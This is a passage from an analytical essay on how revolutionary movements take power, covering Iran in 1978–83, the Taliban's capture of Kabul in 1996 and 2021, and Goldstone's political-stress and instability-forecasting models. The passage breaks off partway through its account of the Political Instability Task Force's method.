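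The philosopher Daniel Little thinks Skocpol's theory changed more than she allowed (*Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran*, blog post, 2014). Her 1982 article accepts that a different leadership might still have taken over in Tehran, or that the country might break up, so a general theory has no fixed sequence to describe. Little suggests looking for smaller mechanisms that recur in many conflicts.

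### Was the state weak?

Kurzman (1996), in *Structural Opportunity and Perceived Opportunity in Social-Movement Theory*, checked the Iranian state for the signs of vulnerability that other scholars had proposed, such as lost social support, foreign pressure, a paralyzed bureaucracy and wavering repression. He concluded that the monarchy was not structurally vulnerable by several objective measures. Iranians nevertheless came to think that protest could succeed, persuaded more by the growth of the opposition than by any change in the state.

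The evidence is in what people said and did at the time. Kurzman (2004) grants in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation* that a few liberals saw an opening in 1977, when the shah briefly relaxed his controls, but remarks to that effect disappear from the record after a crackdown that November. During 1978 people protested while still expecting the army to kill them. Khomeini's delegates in Tehran took no minutes at their meetings because they feared the police. In October 1978 Bazargan visited Khomeini near Paris to urge a gradual plan built around parliamentary elections, and was astonished that Khomeini thought victory was close. Kurzman notes in a summary of his book that the CIA predicted the monarchy would remain stable one hundred days before it fell.

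In Kurzman's account, Iranians changed their minds about joining the movement as their expectations of other people changed. More people joined as the movement grew, because a bigger crowd was safer and because they wanted to be part of something that looked likely to succeed. Economists often expect the opposite, since anyone who wants a movement to win can stay at home and let others take the risk. A worker at a cement factory near Isfahan said he spoke up once he was certain that people were not for the shah. Such expectations can change within days, so nobody, including the respondents, could have predicted the outcome from a survey.

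Kurzman also disputes the importance of the mosques. Abrahamian and many others treat the clergy as the only nationwide organization independent of the state, ready for use when the revolution began. But senior clerics feared reprisals and often turned protesters away. Radicals took over most mosques only late in the revolution, so the mosque network was largely a result of the mobilization. Similarly, the Bolshevik party recruited most of its members after the tsar fell.

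In *The improbable revolt*, a review of Kurzman's book, the Iranian writer Shusha Guppy says Kurzman left out that the army had no equipment for crowd control, that terminal cancer had made the shah even less decisive, and that Khomeini had an extraordinary personality. Eisenstadt disagrees with Kurzman about the state itself. He thinks the shah encouraged the opposition and demoralized the troops by alternating between concessions and shootings, and had made his generals incapable of acting without him.

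Keddie objects that confusion among the participants in a revolution, however complete, does not show that it had no causes. Meteorologists cannot forecast a hurricane months ahead, but they can still trace it back to its origins. Kurzman answers that causes in human affairs have to work through people's minds, so an explanation is doubtful if their thinking shows no sign of it. That is a good argument against saying that Iranians protested *because* the state was weak, but not against saying that their protests succeeded because the state had a weakness that neither they nor the CIA knew about.

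Kurzman's interviews also have limits. Iran refused him a visa in 1989, so he interviewed Iranian traders and tourists in Istanbul, according to his university's magazine, Endeavors. They could afford to travel and were recalling events from ten years earlier. He also used police files, newspapers and memoirs, which largely agree with the interviews.

On the definition used here, the order of events supports Kurzman's account. Through the autumn of 1978 the shah could pay his soldiers and they generally obeyed. The clear signs of breakdown came in December, when soldiers mutinied and there were units that commanders dared not use. By then the general strike was months old and millions were in the streets. The mobilization preceded the breakdown and helped cause it. Eisenstadt's evidence shows that the shah's system of personal control made the army easier to break than its size suggested,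 much as Goodwin would expect of a personal dictatorship.

In the formula, b, the chance of breakdown, rose mainly because of the opposition, so the third term was large. But more cadres would not necessarily have raised b earlier. When Khomeini called for revolt in 1977, he had the same ideas and many of the same followers as he did later, but he got almost no response. People did not yet generally believe that others would turn out. A few thousand more activists might have helped to spread that belief, or they might simply have gone to prison.

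### The second contest, 1979 to 1983

Bazargan's ministers took over the offices of the old state in February 1979 but controlled very little. Bazargan, the prime minister, complained that he had been handed a knife without a blade. Armed committees had appeared in every neighborhood, perhaps 1,500 in Tehran. Many had grown out of groups that handed out food and heating oil from mosques during the strikes. The committees made arrests, patrolled the streets and seized property. Revolutionary courts under clerical judges tried the shah's generals and had them shot, often without telling Bazargan.

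Khomeini's closest clerical allies, led by Ayatollah Mohammad Beheshti, had founded the Islamic Republican Party within days of the victory. In May Khomeini ordered the creation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, partly as a counterweight to a regular army he did not trust. He kept the army because he needed it against Kurdish, Turkmen, Baluch and Arab groups that wanted autonomy, but his government purged it, lightly at first and much more deeply after uncovering a coup plot in July 1980.

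The liberals also made a mistake about the constitution. The first draft, in June 1979, gave no special power to the clergy, and Khomeini was ready to put it to a referendum with few changes, but liberals and leftists insisted on an elected assembly to debate it. Candidates backed by the clerical network, which could get out the vote in small towns, won most of the 73 seats that August. The assembly wrote a new draft that placed a supreme religious jurist above the elected government.

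On 4 November students seized the American embassy because they feared that Bazargan wanted to repair relations with Washington. Khomeini endorsed them the next day, and Bazargan resigned on the 6th. A referendum on 2 and 3 December approved the constitution.

Khomeini's clerical rivals fared no better than his secular ones. Ayatollah Mohammad Kazem Shariatmadari ranked at least as high as Khomeini in the religious hierarchy, had a vast following among Iran's Azeris, and opposed the new constitution. His supporters took over the broadcasting station in Tabriz that December, but he was unwilling to risk civil war. The Guards retook the city, and his party dissolved itself. Shariatmadari had mosques, preachers and students too, so a religious network can't have been enough to win. Khomeini's followers also had weapons and courts, and were willing to use them.

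Abolhassan Banisadr, a lay economist whom Khomeini liked, won the presidency in January 1980 with about three quarters of the vote. The Islamic Republican Party's candidate got almost no votes, but the party won control of parliament that spring, forced a prime minister on Banisadr, and used the committees to break up his meetings. When Iraq invaded in September, Banisadr, as commander in chief, relied on the regular army while the party built up the Guards. In June 1981 Khomeini turned against him and parliament removed him. Banisadr had millions of voters but few people who could hold a building by force. Sihanouk and Russia's Socialist Revolutionaries had been in roughly the same position.

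The People's Mojahedin, a different kind of rival, combined Islam with Marxist ideas. They had been a small guerrilla group under the shah, and only a few dozen experienced members were left when the prisons opened. Within two years they had a mass-circulation newspaper, armed cells and a large following among students and school pupils. They were disciplined and probably the best-organized group outside the government. On 20 June 1981 they brought very large crowds into the streets of Tehran in support of Banisadr. The Guards fired into the crowds, and executions began that night.

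The Mojahedin went underground and tried to destroy the leadership. On 28 June a bomb at the headquarters of the Islamic Republican Party killed Beheshti and more than 70 others. Another on 30 August killed the new president and prime minister. Few insurgents have struck so successfully at the top of a state. But the Guards and committees still obeyed their surviving superiors, elections filled the vacant posts within weeks, and the regime executed thousands of people over the following four years. Its security forces were now paid, commanded and reliable, and skilled cadres could not defeat them. The case supports the low value of w0, in a country whose state had collapsed only two years earlier.

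The secular left had divided by then. The largest faction of the Fadaiyan, a Marxist guerrilla group, supported Khomeini because he opposed America, and so did the Tudeh, Iran's old communist party. Both helped to isolate the liberals and the Mojahedin. The Guards began arresting the Tudeh's leaders in February 1983 and the government banned the party in May, which left the clerics without an organized competitor inside Iran.

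The clerics' organization accomplished a great deal in these four years, mostly by controlling neighborhoods. A committee in each neighborhood could decide who held a rally, who got fuel coupons and who went to prison, long before there was a law on any of it. Neither numbers alone nor conspiratorial skill explains the result, since Banisadr had more votes and the Mojahedin were highly skilled conspirators. The effect of organization is harder to separate from that of Khomeini himself. Guppy thinks his personality is perhaps the simplest explanation of the whole revolution, and without his authority the committees might have fought each other. But Banisadr also had Khomeini's blessing for more than a year, and it did not give him any committees.

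The war with Iraq also helped the clerics. It gave the Guards recruits, money and heavy weapons, so they grew from a few thousand in 1979 to perhaps 150,000 by 1983, and it let the government treat dissent as treason. But the clerics were already well on their way to control before the invasion. By then Bazargan had left office, the constitution was in force and the party controlled parliament.

### A tipping point with deep effects

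In a 2013 essay reproduced in *Homage to Randall Collins* (2014), the sociologist Randall Collins distinguishes two kinds of revolution, which can be used to place the Iranian case. In a breakdown revolution, the state runs out of money, its officials and the rich who profit from it cannot agree on who should pay, and a mass movement then moves into the resulting power vacuum. In a tipping-point revolution, a crowd gathers in the capital and grows until soldiers and officials decide that the ruler is finished and change sides, which brings about the ruler's fall.

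Collins's model for a tipping point without a structural crisis is Paris in February 1848. The king had 30,000 troops in the streets, but many sympathized with the crowd. When nervous soldiers fired a volley that killed about 50 people, the crowd grew, and the king fled on the third day. The new republic had no solution to any deep problem and soon split. In June the army crushed the workers of Paris, and by December voters had elected Napoleon's nephew president. Collins concludes that such tipping points rarely change much and often fail completely.

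He does not classify Iran in 1979. By his ingredients it belongs mostly with Paris, because the treasury was not empty and the rich were not fighting the officials over taxes. Many of the rich left the country instead. The army's behavior also fits, including the conscripts who fired into the air. But the outcome does not fit, since few revolutions have changed a country's law, schools, foreign policy and ruling class as thoroughly as Iran's.

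The difference seems to lie in the months after the old ruler fled. The radicals of Paris had crowds but no means of keeping control of the government, while the moderates had a loyal army by June. Khomeini's followers had their own armed men in every district within weeks, and they faced an army that had just declared itself neutral and lost its generals to firing squads. Collins would expect only limited change in a state that had not been bankrupt. He gives little attention to the possibility that a movement could bring about deeper change by building a new state while the old one is idle.

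His comparison with Beijing in 1989 also bears on whether the shah had to fall. The Chinese leaders faced a crowd that reached a million, and the local police were unsure what to do. The leaders called in troops from distant regions, but residents blocked the convoys, and after a few days the troops pulled back to bases outside the city. The leaders then moved their most reliable units to the front, set some to watch the others for defection, and cleared the streets with great violence. The shah kept the same badly equipped conscripts in front of the same crowds for most of a year, and his generals could not plan together. Kurzman would answer that no army is equipped to coerce an entire population that has stopped working, and by December 1978 this was close to the truth. A ruthless government might still have kept the crisis from reaching that point by acting in the spring.

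The men who took over in Iran studied the shah's mistakes. Eisenstadt credits them with building specialized security forces, using force in measured amounts and frightening opponents one at a time. In 2009 huge crowds again filled Tehran to protest a disputed presidential election. The Revolutionary Guards and their volunteer militia stayed loyal, the government brought out crowds of its own, and the protests failed.

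## The Taliban's two victories, 1994–1996 and 2020–2021

The Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996, lost it to an American-led campaign in November 2001, and captured it again in August 2021. Their beliefs and home region stayed largely the same, but the state they faced changed. In 1994 Afghanistan hardly had a state. From 2001 to 2020 foreign troops and aircraft protected the Afghan state, and by the summer of 2021 most of that protection had gone. Of the famous cases, this one comes closest to testing the same movement under different conditions.

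### A breakdown that nobody won

Soviet troops had kept a communist government in power in Kabul since 1979. After they left in February 1989, President Mohammad Najibullah stayed in power for three more years, though most observers had expected him to fall within months to the mujahideen, the guerrilla parties that had fought the Soviet army. Moscow kept sending money, fuel, food and weapons, and Najibullah gave much of this aid to militias that might otherwise have fought him. The aid ended at the start of 1992. Within weeks Abdul Rashid Dostum, whose Uzbek militia held much of the north, turned against him. Army units went over to whichever mujahideen party shared their ethnic background, and the government fell by the end of April.

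No contender was strong enough to replace the communist government throughout Afghanistan. Ahmad Shah Massoud, a Tajik commander, entered Kabul with Dostum's help and defended it for a new president, Burhanuddin Rabbani. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, who led the most tightly organized of the mujahideen parties and had received the largest share of Pakistan's aid, shelled the city from the south. The fighting killed many thousands of people, and Rabbani's ministers governed little outside the capital. In Kandahar, the main southern city, rival commanders divided the streets among themselves and collected tolls on the roads.

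The state had already broken down before the Taliban existed, so b drops out of the formula and only w1, the chance of winning, is left to explain. The puzzle is why that chance was so much higher for a group that started two years after its rivals.

### From Spin Boldak to Kabul

"Taliban" means students, here religious students. The first members were mostly Pashtuns, Afghanistan's largest ethnic group, from villages around Kandahar. Their leader, Mullah Mohammad Omar, was a village preacher who had lost an eye fighting the Soviet army. The standard account of their rise is *Taliban* (2000) by Ahmed Rashid, a Pakistani journalist who reported on it. According to Rashid, about 200 of them captured the border post of Spin Boldak in October 1994, along with an arms depot that held some 18,000 rifles. Weeks later they freed a Pakistani trade convoy that commanders had stopped near Kandahar,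 then took the city after light fighting. The city's strongest commander, who had 2,500 men, did not resist, and some of his aides later claimed that Pakistan's intelligence service had paid him. The Taliban absorbed his men and sent him home to his village.

By December 1994 about 12,000 students had joined the Taliban, many of them from religious schools for Afghan refugees in Pakistan. Within three months the movement controlled 12 of the country's 31 provinces. Hekmatyar abandoned his base outside Kabul in February 1995 as the Taliban approached. Massoud's army drove them back from the capital in March, and Ismail Khan, who ruled the western city of Herat, also beat them that spring. They replaced their losses with new volunteers from the schools, took Herat in September, and besieged Kabul for a year. In September 1996 the eastern city of Jalalabad fell to them with little fighting,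 after the head of its ruling council had left, reportedly for a large payment. They could now reach Kabul from the east, and on 26 September Massoud withdrew to avoid encirclement.

By then the Taliban had perhaps 25,000 fighters, about as many as Massoud may have had around Kabul, but their rivals had started with far more tanks, artillery and aircraft. Pakistan's support is the simplest explanation for the Taliban's victory, but Hekmatyar had received more of it over many more years, and had a disciplined party, and still failed to take Kabul. Pakistan's interior minister had organized the convoy that the Taliban rescued, because he wanted a safe road to Central Asia. Rashid describes fuel, trucks, ammunition, advisers and volunteers coming from Pakistan, though its government denied arming the movement. Without this help the Taliban might have remained a power only in the south.

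The Taliban also offered terms that local commanders and their men could accept. Hekmatyar demanded obedience to his party and had spent years fighting other Pashtun leaders. The Taliban asked commanders to give up their heavy weapons and toll posts, but spared their lives and sometimes let them keep some money. Commanders who refused had trouble holding on to their men, who had little reason to die fighting religious students from the next district. The political scientist Abdulkader Sinno similarly argues in *Organizations at War in Afghanistan and Beyond* (2008) that the Taliban won over the followers of Pashtun leaders, leaving the leaders with nobody to command. Traders also gained, since they paid one toll instead of dozens. Rashid reports that truckers in one border town gave the movement about $130,000 in a single day in March 1995.

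These bargains worked much less well outside the Pashtun areas. A commander's soldiers and neighbors might not follow him when he changed sides. In May 1997 one of Dostum's generals defected and let the Taliban into Mazar-i-Sharif, the main northern city. They began disarming the local militias, and within days the city rose against them. Their opponents killed hundreds of them in the streets and around 2,000 more as prisoners. The Taliban captured the city by force the following year and massacred members of its Hazara minority, but they never took the last corner of the northeast.

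### Twenty years against a state with a patron

The Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda, which attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. American bombing began on 7 October and helped the Taliban's Afghan enemies take Kabul on 13 November and Kandahar in early December. Commanders changed sides again, this time against the Taliban. "Everyone flipped their cards overnight," retired General David Barno, who commanded US forces there from 2003 to 2005, told the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog Congress had set up to monitor American spending in the country.

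The new government had a constitution, elections and eventually the most expensive army in Afghan history. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) puts American spending on the army and police at nearly $90 billion. The Taliban rebuilt in Pakistan, where their leaders had refuge and their recruits had training camps, and spread back into the countryside. In 2009 President Barack Obama sent more troops and agreed to expand the Afghan forces to 352,000.

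Most foreign combat troops left at the end of 2014. In 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, the first provincial capital to fall since 2001, and held it for 15 days before American forces helped retake it. An Afghan army corps in the south collapsed the same year. In August 2018 the Taliban broke into Ghazni, less than 100 miles from Kabul, and American forces intervened again. In the autumn of 2020 American forces bombed the Taliban to defend the southern provincial capitals of Kandahar and Lashkar Gah. The Taliban gained ground elsewhere. According to the *Long War Journal*, an American website that maps the conflict, the government controlled 217 of 407 districts in November 2017 and only 129 by April 2021.

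Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the American research organization CNA, told Task & Purpose that US officials had put the Taliban at 20,000 to 30,000 fighters in 2014. By 2021 he was using a figure of about 60,000, plus some 90,000 members of local militias. Part of this growth may reflect better counting. The table leaves out the militias. It assumes an Afghan population of 16 million in 1994, 17 million in 1996, 33 million in 2014 and 40 million in 2021, though Afghanistan had not completed a census since 1979.

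| Date | Taliban fighters | Inhabitants per fighter | Government forces on paper per fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | about 200 | 80,000 | no national army |
| December 1994 | about 12,000 | 1,300 | no national army |
| September 1996 | perhaps 25,000 | 680 | perhaps 1 (Massoud's men) |
| 2014 | 20,000 to 30,000 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 12 to 18 |
| Early 2021 | about 60,000 | 670 | 5 |

The years from 2015 to 2020 are the best evidence in the Afghan case that the Taliban could not take power until the state broke down. The movement roughly doubled or tripled in size, captured better weapons, formed an elite infantry unit and ran shadow governments in much of the country. This won it villages and roads, but it could not hold any provincial capital for more than about two weeks. Its chance of seizing the central government while the state still worked (w0) remained close to zero as long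 as American aircraft would defend cities that were about to fall.

### The Doha agreement

On 29 February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. The United States promised to withdraw all its troops and contractors within 14 months. The Taliban promised not to attack the United States or its allies, or let others do so from Afghan soil, and to begin peace talks with the Afghan government. The Afghan government did not sign it, because the Taliban had refused to talk to that government before reaching terms with the United States. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) lists this exclusion among six causes of the government's fall, because it suggested to Afghans that the United States was abandoning the government.

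The United States also promised the Taliban the release of 5,000 prisoners held by the Afghan government, in exchange for 1,000 of the government's men. President Ashraf Ghani agreed after American officials threatened to withhold aid. By September 2020 all 5,000 were free, and according to press reports most returned to the war. One resumed his post as the Taliban's deputy governor for the southern province of Helmand and led the attack on the provincial capital in the summer of 2021.

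The agreement changed the war well before the Americans left. US forces carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019, the most in at least a decade, and Afghan officials told SIGAR that their forces were regaining ground. In 2020 US forces carried out 1,631, nearly half of them in the two months before the signing. The monthly average fell from roughly 620 in 2019 to about 85 after the signing. Both sides accepted that US forces would stop "offensive" operations, but they disagreed about what the word covered. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the Afghan army in Helmand, said American aircraft could strike only Taliban who were shooting from within 150 meters of a checkpoint. Another Afghan official remembered the limit as 500 meters. SIGAR could not check either account because the Defense and State Departments would not hand over the agreement's classified annexes.

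Under American pressure to help the talks, the government also ordered its troops to attack only when the Taliban were preparing to attack. Its special forces carried out about half as many missions as a year earlier, and Taliban attacks rose by 45 percent. The insurgents could now gather in large numbers around isolated bases, which would have been suicidal in 2019.

Ghani did not believe the Americans would leave. A 2014 security agreement was supposed to last until 2024 and beyond unless either side gave two years' notice, and Washington had postponed its departure several times. When his intelligence service told him in April 2021 that President Joe Biden was about to announce a full withdrawal, his vice president called it a plot and Ghani ignored the briefing. Biden made the announcement five days later, on 14 April.

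### Aircraft without mechanics

The contractors mattered almost as much as the bombers, because the Afghan air force depended on foreign mechanics. The army held the country through hundreds or thousands of small checkpoints, and by the end of 2020 the Taliban had cut so many roads that supplies went mostly by air. Afghans had been learning to maintain their Soviet-designed helicopters, but the Pentagon began to replace these with Black Hawks, which moved the date for self-sufficiency back to at least 2030.

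Between April and June 2021 three quarters of the contracted mechanics left. Schroden's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (2021) reports that the share of Black Hawks ready to fly dropped from 77 percent to 39 percent over the same period, just as units under attack needed three times as many missions. Damaged helicopters went to Dubai, where repairs took weeks or months instead of the day that contractors in Afghanistan had needed. The commandos, the army's most capable soldiers, carried enough supplies for 72 hours, but corps commanders had them hold checkpoints for much longer.

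Soldiers at those checkpoints ran out of food, water and ammunition. A woman in Ghazni province said the local garrison drank rainwater during a week-long siege, then fought for an hour and a half before giving up.

### How many soldiers there were

On paper, the government had about 300,000 soldiers and police in 2021. As in Cambodia, some existed only on the payroll. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed afterwards that at least 80 percent were "ghosts", which would leave at most 60,000 real people. Atta Mohammad Noor, a northern strongman, guessed that there were 50,000 to 100,000 soldiers.

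Some former officers disagreed. Sadat said a new biometric pay system had almost ended the problem in the army, and the American training command reported enrolling 97 percent of army personnel. SIGAR's audit of 175,195 army records found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones, together fewer than 5 percent. But an audit of records cannot show whether an enrolled soldier is still at his post, and the pandemic had stopped the inspections that might have shown this. The police were certainly worse. The interior minister could find only 6,000 of the 17,000 local police on his rolls, and shortly before the end an official who had expected 14,000 police to be defending Kandahar city learned that there were about 700. SIGAR concluded that nobody knows the true strength of the forces in the final months.

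Payenda and Noor both had reasons to blame others, and the real total was probably above their estimates and well below the official figure. Schroden had tried to correct the official figure in January 2021 by subtracting support staff and people who were sick or on leave from the about 289,000 soldiers and police on the rolls. This left roughly 96,000 soldiers and 83,000 police in the field on an ordinary day.

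| Estimate for 2021 | Government forces | Per Taliban fighter (60,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized strength | 352,000 | 5.9 |
| Payroll | about 300,000 | 5 |
| Schroden, in the field | about 180,000 | 3 |
| Noor, soldiers only | 50,000 to 100,000 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Payenda | at most 60,000 | at most 1 |

The police are the weak part of the third estimate. Schroden judged them about equal to the Taliban's 90,000 militiamen, so the government's advantage was in its soldiers, who outnumbered Taliban fighters by about one and a half to one.

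Many of the real soldiers had not been paid for months. Even a well-run ministry could not have paid them without foreign help, because Afghanistan itself paid less than a tenth of the cost of its forces. By the definition used for the other cases, the state depended on others for its ability to pay its army. It was also losing the ability to rely on that army before the Taliban's main offensive. In December 2020 troops abandoned 200 checkpoints around Kandahar. In April 2021 a police officer in charge of 30 outposts near Herat reported that the men at one had sold out to the Taliban, another had fallen, and at least 30 of his men had deserted.

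### Surrender by negotiation

The Taliban's offensive began on 1 May 2021, when the American withdrawal formally started. In many districts, fighters first cut the roads to an outpost and waited for its supplies to run low. Then a Taliban military leader, or one of the Invitation and Guidance Committees the movement had set up to win over government personnel, telephoned the outpost's commander with an offer. The soldiers could hand over their weapons and go home unharmed, sometimes with money for the journey, or stay and die. A district police chief in Wardak, near Kabul, counted more than ten such calls before he gave up his headquarters in May. Village elders, often handpicked Taliban supporters, then repeated the offer in person. The Taliban also asked soldiers' families to persuade them.

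One elder in Laghman province, east of Kabul, described his message as "your situation is bad — reinforcements aren't coming". This was usually true and therefore hard to rebut. Elders there negotiated with the men at seven outposts for about ten days, and at least 120 soldiers and police walked to the provincial center without their arms. Across four provinces, 26 outposts and bases surrendered in this way in May.

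Each surrender made the next more likely. The Taliban showed captured vehicles and disarmed soldiers on social media, and spread a rumor that the Americans had secretly promised them certain districts. A former official told SIGAR that police who had not been paid for months would accept 5,000 afghanis (about $60) and leave. The soldiers beside them assumed the police had made a deal and the Taliban would slaughter whoever stayed, so they ran too. At Spin Boldak, the border post where the movement had won its first battle in 1994, a resident heard the Taliban tell policemen through loudspeakers that their commanders had already surrendered.

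The mechanism resembles the one Kurzman found in Iran, where people joined the crowds because they expected others to join. An Afghan soldier had to guess whether his neighbors would fight, and the Taliban worked hard to persuade him that they would not. Castro's treatment of prisoners in Cuba had a similar effect, but on a much smaller scale. The Taliban did not always keep their side of the bargain, and later went after some of the men who had surrendered.

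The method worked best on small, hungry garrisons, but some government forces fought back. Schroden gives a month-by-month account that disputes the description by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, of an army that crumbled in 11 days without significant resistance. Afghan television counted nearly 1,700 soldiers, police and civilians killed or wounded in June, the deadliest month in decades. One garrison in the northwest fought for days until its ammunition ran out. In Lashkar Gah the police headquarters held out through a 20-day siege, and in Herat soldiers and militiamen pushed the Taliban out of the city center more than once.

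In June the Taliban captured 127 district centers, and the government recovered ten of them. By mid-July the *Long War Journal* counted 216 districts under Taliban control, up from 77 in April. The Taliban had also seized border posts whose customs duties helped fund the government. The government kept its forces spread out because leaving remote districts would look like defeat. It sent reinforcements to the south, the Taliban's homeland, but the Taliban concentrated early on the north, where resistance to them had been strongest in the 1990s. This choice looks deliberate, though few Taliban accounts of their plans exist, and it deprived their old enemies of a base for further resistance.

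### The fall of the capitals, 6 to 15 August

No provincial capital had fallen by the end of July. Zaranj, in the southwest, fell first, on 6 August, after its defenders fled to Iran. Sheberghan, Dostum's home city, fell the next day, and Kunduz, Sar-e-Pul and Taloqan on 8 August. Aybak fell without fighting on the 9th, when a former member of parliament changed sides with his militia. The governor of Ghazni gave up his city on the 12th after negotiating safe passage for himself, and government troops arrested him when he reached them. Herat, Kandahar and Lashkar Gah fell on the 12th and 13th. By 15 August six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. Ghani flew out of the country that day, and the Taliban entered the presidential palace.

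In ten days the Taliban took 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces. The last, Panjshir, held out until 6 September, and the Taliban announced an interim government the next day. An Afghan squadron commander had brought 12 attack helicopters to Kabul on 14 August to defend the city, but said everyone who could fly left when the president did. Like Batista's officers in Cuba, they saw nothing left to defend once their leader had fled.

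The Taliban easily met the one-year test both times. They ruled from Kabul for five years after 1996, and in 2021 they took over a working civil service. SIGAR found a year later that they had dissolved several ministries and given most senior posts to their own members, but had mostly left lower-ranking officials in place. The finance and health ministries and the central bank still carried out basic functions. The Taliban could therefore govern 40 million people without finding tens of thousands of trained administrators of their own.

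### What the forecast got right

Schroden's January 2021 assessment is valuable because he wrote it before the Taliban won. He compared the two sides on five points to judge which would be stronger if the Americans left. He gave the government a slight advantage in numbers and a strong one in technology. He judged that the Taliban had more money relative to their needs, a slightly better strategy, and much better cohesion, the willingness of units to hold together when they seem to be losing. He judged foreign support a draw, because the Taliban needed Pakistan as the government needed the United States. Overall, he gave the Taliban a slight advantage that would grow faster and faster as the government's equipment wore out.

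His reasoning about equipment and cohesion was accurate, but he expected much more resistance in the cities, and on 12 August he wrote publicly that he had been wrong. His method added up strengths one at a time, which works poorly for an army whose soldiers each decide whether to fight by watching the others. He had written that the Afghan forces would collapse quickly as their chance of victory fell, but had treated this as one factor among five. American commanders had made a similar mistake by counting weapons and trained men. SIGAR notes that their measures did not cover the will to fight.

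### The patron or the movement

SIGAR's interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), called two US presidents' decision to withdraw the "single most important factor" in the defeat. The summary of the final report, nine months later, dropped that phrase. It lists the withdrawal first among six short-term causes, which also include Ghani's interference in the army and the Taliban's campaign, and adds eight older ones, including corruption and an army built to depend on American help. SIGAR relied heavily on former Afghan officials because the Pentagon and the State Department denied it access to their staff. Many of those officials had good reason to blame Washington or Ghani, who had left the country and could not easily retaliate.

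The timing strongly suggests that the withdrawal of foreign troops, rather than any sudden improvement in the Taliban, explains the victory in 2021. The movement had failed to keep any large city for almost two decades, then won within four months of the final withdrawal announcement. The withdrawal alone may not have been enough, however, because Najibullah's government lasted three years after Soviet troops left. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield credits Najibullah's leadership and thinks Ghani's was fatal. Ghani replaced commanders repeatedly, drove away the northern strongmen and refused to arm their militias properly. A former interior minister told SIGAR that "nobody wanted to die for Ghani."

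Najibullah had Soviet money until the end of 1991, and his government fell within four months of losing it. Ghani still had promises of American money in 2021, but his government had lost aircraft, mechanics and the belief that help would come. Both governments fell soon after losing what their forces could not replace. Better leadership might have held Kabul for longer, but it probably could not have kept the helicopters flying without mechanics. Syria's army collapsed in a similar way in 2024, when its patrons did not come to its rescue.

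The second reading is that the withdrawal was an opportunity for every armed group in Afghanistan, but the Taliban were best placed to use it. Dostum, Noor and Ismail Khan had once raised armies on their reputations, but they had lost many of their best fighters through 20 years of comfort, and their militias dissolved when they fled or surrendered. The Islamic State's Afghan branch was at least as radical as the Taliban, but it had perhaps 2,000 fighters and little support among the elders. Only the Taliban had enough men to surround hundreds of garrisons at once, contacts who could speak to each one, and enough control over their own fighters to make a promise of safe passage believable.

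Najibullah's fall in 1992 shows what might have happened without such an organization. His government also lost its patron and its soldiers also changed sides, but they went over to half a dozen rival parties, which then fought each other for years. In 2021 almost all the defections benefited the Taliban. The state fell both times because it lost its patron, but the second collapse led to a new government instead of civil war because one movement took over rather than several rivals. On this evidence, the Taliban's organization added little to their chance of taking Kabul before 2020 but a great deal afterwards.

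The Taliban's survival as a single movement may have helped bring about the American withdrawal. They could not defeat the American army, but they kept the war costly enough that three presidents in a row wanted to end it. Their refusal to negotiate with Kabul first made the American exit the subject of the talks. American domestic politics, which a movement of 60,000 could not control, still decided the date. But if the movement had broken up in 2010, nobody could have signed the Doha agreement on its behalf, and the United States could have left a few thousand troops in Afghanistan at little cost, as its own generals wanted.

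## Studies of many countries, 1991–2022

The Bolsheviks, the Khmer Rouge and the Taliban each won after a government had lost control of its soldiers. We can't tell from these three cases how often governments lose that control, or how often some other group benefits when they do. Answering those questions requires samples that include countries and years without such a breakdown.

### Population, money and elites

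Goldstone's *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) examines why large states from England to China broke down in the decades around 1640 and again between the late eighteenth century and 1850, but seldom in the century between. Population had grown before both waves of breakdown and stagnated between them.

In England the number of people roughly doubled between the 1520s and 1640. Food prices rose faster than wages, so laborers became poorer and many moved to London. The crown collected taxes on outdated valuations, so its income lagged behind prices. It sold land and borrowed to cover the difference. Landowning families had more surviving sons than estates and offices to give them, and the sons who missed out had reason to join a faction.

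Goldstone combined these pressures in an index of political stress, usually written with the Greek letter psi:

psi = mass mobilization potential × elite competition × fiscal distress

For England he estimated the first factor from real wages, the growth of cities and the proportion of young people. He used university enrollment to measure elite competition and a rough scale of the crown's financial trouble to measure fiscal distress. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, later wrote the factors as ratios that suit modern statistics. His mass factor is the inverse of the relative wage (wages divided by output per person), multiplied by the share of people living in cities and by the share aged 20 to 29. His elite factor rises with the number of elite members per available post and falls as their relative incomes rise. His fiscal factor is government debt as a share of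 national output, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

If relative wages fall by a fifth, the urban share rises from 50 to 60 percent, and the share of people in their twenties rises from 15 to 18 percent, the mass factor becomes 1.8 times as large (1.25 × 1.2 × 1.2). If the other two factors also become 1.8 times as large, psi is nearly six times as high. If the government instead halves its debt while the mass and elite factors grow as before, psi is only about 1.6 times as high. Multiplying the factors reflects Goldstone's view that one kind of pressure alone seldom brings down a state.

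The index has no natural threshold at which a state fails, and Goldstone calculated it for countries whose fate he already knew. It also has no term for the people who might take over. In China, the rebel leader Li Zicheng captured Beijing from the collapsing Ming dynasty in April 1644. Manchu armies from beyond the Great Wall drove him out about six weeks later, and their dynasty ruled until 1912. Goldstone thought similar pressures explained why these states broke down, but not why the results differed so much.

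### A forecast with four variables

Two decades later Goldstone helped build a forecasting model for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) asked which stable countries would become unstable two years later. Their data cover countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. They counted civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, and "adverse regime changes", which range from coups against democracies to radical revolutions and the collapse of central authority. They found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of 1.9 percent.

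Because the events were rare, the researchers used a method that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. They matched each of 117 onsets with three randomly chosen countries from the same region and year that had stayed stable, and compared conditions two years before the onset. Then they repeated the comparison with new sets of stable countries.

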